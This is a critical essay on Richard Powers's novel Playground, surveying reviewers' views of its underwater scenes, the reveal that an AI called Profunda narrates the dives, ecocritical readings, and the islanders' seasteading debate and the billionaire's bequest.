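Critics who disagree about most of *Playground* agree that Powers writes well about the sea. Levitin disliked the characters and dialogue but found the seascapes evocative, though she added that "descriptions of cuttlefish alone do not a novel make". Maitzen thought the underwater descriptions had more energy than anything else in the book. Athitakis was doubtful at first because life underwater made him think of Jules Verne, *Jaws* and *Finding Nemo*, but he praised the prose as "sinuous and pleasurable" once a giant ray appears. Maitzen, who disliked the novel, and Cooperman, who loved it, quote the same passage, in which Evie Beaulieu floats over a reef as "a powerless angel hovering above a metropolis".

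The critics don't entirely agree. Adinolfi tired of the similes, and a reviewer excerpted on Book Marks says the deep-sea creatures "don't always dazzle with novelty".

### The cuttlefish and the manta ray

Critics return most often to two scenes. In one, Evie watches a cuttlefish dance. It ignores her and, with no other cuttlefish around, goes through postures that biologists thought it used only for competition or display. It turns white, then seems to burst into flame, and its arms become swords, like those of the Hindu goddess Kali. Marler quotes the line "The cuttlefish was putting on a play." Evie never finds out what the colours mean.

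The other scene takes place off Makatea, when Evie is 92. A giant manta ray she calls the Loner keeps swimming back to feel her air bubbles on its belly, and she decides that it is playing. She was trained not to see human motives in animals, but she has lost patience with that rule. She thinks it began as a sensible precaution but now supports human exceptionalism, the belief that people have nothing in common with other living things.

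Both scenes belong to the third-person chapters. Within the fiction, then, their author is Profunda, a machine that has never been in the sea.

### Who was in the water?

For Maitzen, this discovery "sucked the life out of the ocean parts". She wanted to call the twist duplicity, though she admitted the word was strange to use about fiction. It reminded her of Kate Atkinson's *A God in Ruins*, which also undermines its own story at the end but had at least moved her before doing so. Cooperman, by contrast, wanted to reread the whole book and go diving with Evie again once she understood the ending.

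Evie was always a fictional character, but the reveal takes away readers' assumption that somebody inside the story saw these things. That loss matters much more to readers who enjoyed the cuttlefish as an episode in Evie's life than to those who enjoyed it as natural history. Maitzen partly belongs to the second group, because she called the underwater writing "fun just on its merits" and gave Powers the credit.

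The reveal also affects the two scenes differently. Evie ends her book for young people with the cuttlefish, and Todd read that book as a boy. *An Oceanic Tale* (Bezrukov and Bohovyk, 2025) quotes a shorter description from early in the novel, apparently from Todd's own chapters, in which the cuttlefish performs "a long, wild color-dance for no one". So Profunda seems to be elaborating on something Evie really saw and wrote down.

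Profunda invented the manta scene, including Evie's argument against human exceptionalism. Evie died in her seventies, so she never dived off Makatea at 92, though Profunda may have borrowed the ray from something she wrote.

### From manta rays to machines

Harrison says Evie's view of animals "chimes" with what the novel suggests about AI. If people were wrong to think that only humans play, they may also be wrong to think that only humans can make art. Powers makes a similar connection in the University of Illinois Alumni Association's interview *Mother Ocean* (2025), where he says that "AI started in the ocean along with the rest of us". He means that the first cells, humans and software all belong to one web of things that evolve and explore the world through play.

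Profunda agrees with him. Near the end, Profunda, who narrates this part of the story, asks what all creatures, "even me", are doing but playing. The machine must be counting itself as a creature.

But the case that the manta is playing is stronger than the case that the AI is. Evie has watched sea animals for decades, and she thinks of the ray as a cousin whose last common ancestor with her lived 440 million years ago. Shared descent is a reason to expect some shared behaviour. Profunda resembles people because it learned from what they wrote, and it could produce playful sentences whether or not it experienced anything like play. A reader can accept that the manta is playing and remain undecided about the AI. The wisest person in Profunda's story also rejects human exceptionalism, a view that helps Profunda's own case.

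Still, the parallel gives the sea a purpose in the book that Maitzen doesn't allow for when she says *Playground* only "pretends to be a novel about oceans". Ron Charles treats the AI's view of the planet as a source of the novel's power. In the excerpt on Norton's page, he says he knows no other novel that shows the damaged planet through "such an expansive and disorienting vision". He also says Powers connects AI with "our longing for friendship, paradise and immortality".

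Charles was keeping the reveal secret, so he doesn't explain how an artificial narrator improves a story about the oceans. One possible answer is that the reef, like Rafi, is something lost that the machine brings back. In *An extract from Playground by Richard Powers*, on The Booker Prizes' website, Powers says that he often snorkelled in the South China Sea as a boy in Bangkok, and that his older sister's death brought those years back. In the fuller version that Marler quotes, he adds that the reefs he swam in "were mostly gone".

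Marler also reports that Powers has been obsessed for decades with *Solaris*, Stanisław Lem's 1961 novel, and feels he has long been trying to rewrite it. Lem's book is about a planet whose only living thing is an ocean that nobody can understand. The ocean makes living copies of people from the scientists' pasts, including dead lovers. Marler brings in *Solaris* to discuss how alien other minds may be. She doesn't mention that Profunda makes a copy of Todd's dead friend for him, a closer resemblance that would have given away the ending. Powers seems to have divided the traits of Lem's ocean between the sea animals, which have its strangeness, and a machine that can copy the dead.

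### An ecological reading that sets the AI aside

The fullest study of the sea in *Playground* is Di Cristofaro's *See Below the Surface of the Waves* (Ecozon@, 2026). It argues that Powers undermines human exceptionalism by making sea creatures seem both like and unlike people.

Di Cristofaro begins with the difference between looking at the sea from above and being in it. The Californian investors see a surface to build on. Their promotional video zooms in from space to Makatea but stops at the waterline, while Evie's dives take the reader below it.

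Powers often compares sea animals to people. Off Makatea, small fish and shrimp pick parasites off larger fish at a place Evie calls "Makatea Spa", with workers and clients. In her book, she describes a sea otter wrapping her pup in kelp before diving for food. As a scientist, Evie was amazed, but as a mother she thought "Of course", because the otter didn't want her child to float away.

Critics of this kind of writing say it turns animals into humans in disguise. Di Cristofaro answers with the philosopher Val Plumwood, who thought some humanizing was unavoidable and judged it by whether it harmed the animal. He also quotes Powers, who compares humanizing animals to a homeopathic dose of poison and admits to "a little bit of bait-and-switch". Powers draws readers in with the animals' resemblance to humans, then shows them something they can't understand. For example, a gray whale finds Evie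 a year after she freed it of parasites, and she can't explain how it knew her. Di Cristofaro thinks such moments are more common in *Playground* than in *The Overstory*, because people live among trees but rarely meet anything from the deep sea.

He says in his introduction that an AI narrates these scenes, and suggests that this, too, challenges the idea that only humans tell stories. He then sets the subject aside to concentrate on the animals.

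Yet he takes his title from a sentence about Profunda, the AI that answers the islanders' questions about seasteading frankly but "could not see below the surface of the waves". Di Cristofaro concludes that its knowledge is "land-based" and misses what is unique about the ocean. By his own account of the plot, the same AI narrates all the dives he goes on to discuss, but he doesn't address this difficulty. His article never returns to the narrator and ends with Truk lagoon, where sea life has covered sunken warships and the remains of their sailors.

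Much of his argument doesn't depend on who is narrating. The comparisons and mysteries are in the text whoever narrates, and readers can learn from them to look at a cuttlefish differently. The sentence about the waves still makes sense if Profunda has no information about Makatea's reef but has read Evie and other divers, which would put it in much the same position as most readers. The Australian Conservation Foundation's *Diving into Playground* opens with whale skeletons in museums and asks how such an animal can "exist in a place we never see".

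Evie's attack on the rule against humanizing animals is more vulnerable. Its authority comes from her decades of observation, but nobody is observing anything in the manta scene. Similarly, when she admits that she doesn't understand an animal, the humility may be hers, taken from her book, or Profunda may be imitating the way naturalists write. Di Cristofaro would need to address the narrator to say which.

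The reveal is a bigger problem for Bezrukov and Bohovyk. They contrast the cuttlefish's dance with algorithms, which they call "blind, functional and empty", and they treat the island myths that Ina tells her children as a kind of memory that machines can't recognize. They never mention that a machine narrates most of this. Profunda presumably also narrates the novel's opening myth of Ta'aroa, the Polynesian creator god, since it is in the third person. (At one point they describe Ta'aroa himself as a "super-advanced computer system", apparently by mistake.) Even if the myths are older than the AI and Profunda only repeats them, an algorithm is still helping to keep them alive, which is the job Bezrukov and Bohovyk give to Ina.

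### A fair debate, written by one side

Marler and Harrison both admire the islanders' debate about seasteading. Marler says the case for the investors' money is "no straw man", and Harrison finds it a thorough analysis of plausible points of view. Supporters want what the island lacks, above all medical care, which Starkey stresses. Opponents fear for the environment and dread "eternal colonialism". Anyone who can write their own name may vote, including children, but Schwehn (2025), in *The ocean's infinite game*, highlights the question of who will vote for the reef, which the voting rules can't settle.

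Ulin was less satisfied. He writes that the islanders argue and then decide, but that the ethical implications for their culture and for the sea "remain moot". He doesn't ask Powers for an easy answer. His complaint is compatible with Marler's praise, since a writer can present both sides fairly and still do little with the result.

The reveal makes Profunda's fairness harder to judge. Marler was surprised that Profunda seemed to have been programmed "for accuracy, not persuasion". It uses the words "harm" and "damage", and even tries to price the island's lost resources in French Pacific francs. But Profunda wrote this flattering account of its own honesty, along with both sides of the debate and the result. It does portray a project that Todd is backing as harmful, which suggests it wasn't simply trying to please him. But Todd wants forgiveness, and he can only be forgiven in the story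 if he has done something wrong.

### The billionaire's bequest

Ulin's word "moot" suits the ending, perhaps better than he intended. The islanders had to choose between staying poor and risking their reef, but Todd's bequest means they no longer have to decide how much damage to accept in return for a clinic.

Powers told the University of Illinois Alumni Association that Makatea interested him because of "the disproportion in interests" between huge capitalist nations and a few islanders. The bequest is a much better deal for the islanders than phosphate mining or seasteading, since Ina controls the money and nobody has to damage the island to get it. But it leaves the disproportion in place, because the island's future again depends on an outsider's money, which the islanders get only because he had a change of heart.

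Boyagoda's phrase "fantasy fiction for rich white people" fits best here. Todd says in his own chapters that what he has left to live for is "to be buried at sea". Profunda grants the wish and provides grateful islanders to carry it out. The man whose investment threatened the reef ends up paying to protect the sea, without giving up anything while he is alive. If the fantasy is Todd's, as Boyagoda thinks, Powers may be inviting readers to see through it. He gives them little help, though, because in his ending the islanders have no other way to get a clinic and keep their reef.

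Schwehn doesn't mention the AI narrator, but he objects to the kind of comfort it provides. He describes the closing pages as a game that tries to atone for past sins, and says that atonement, forgiveness and love "lie beyond the functions of intelligence or wealth". Profunda's ending relies on the AI's intelligence and Todd's wealth.

A kinder reading is possible because Todd is still alive when he asks for the ending. According to MPR News' *Richard Powers brings to life the death of the world's oceans* (2024), Powers hopes storytelling will make people see the sea with fresh wonder and act to preserve it. Profunda's story could have that effect on Todd, who loved the ocean as a boy and has a fortune to leave. He could still give the money to Ina, but the novel seems to end before readers learn whether he does.
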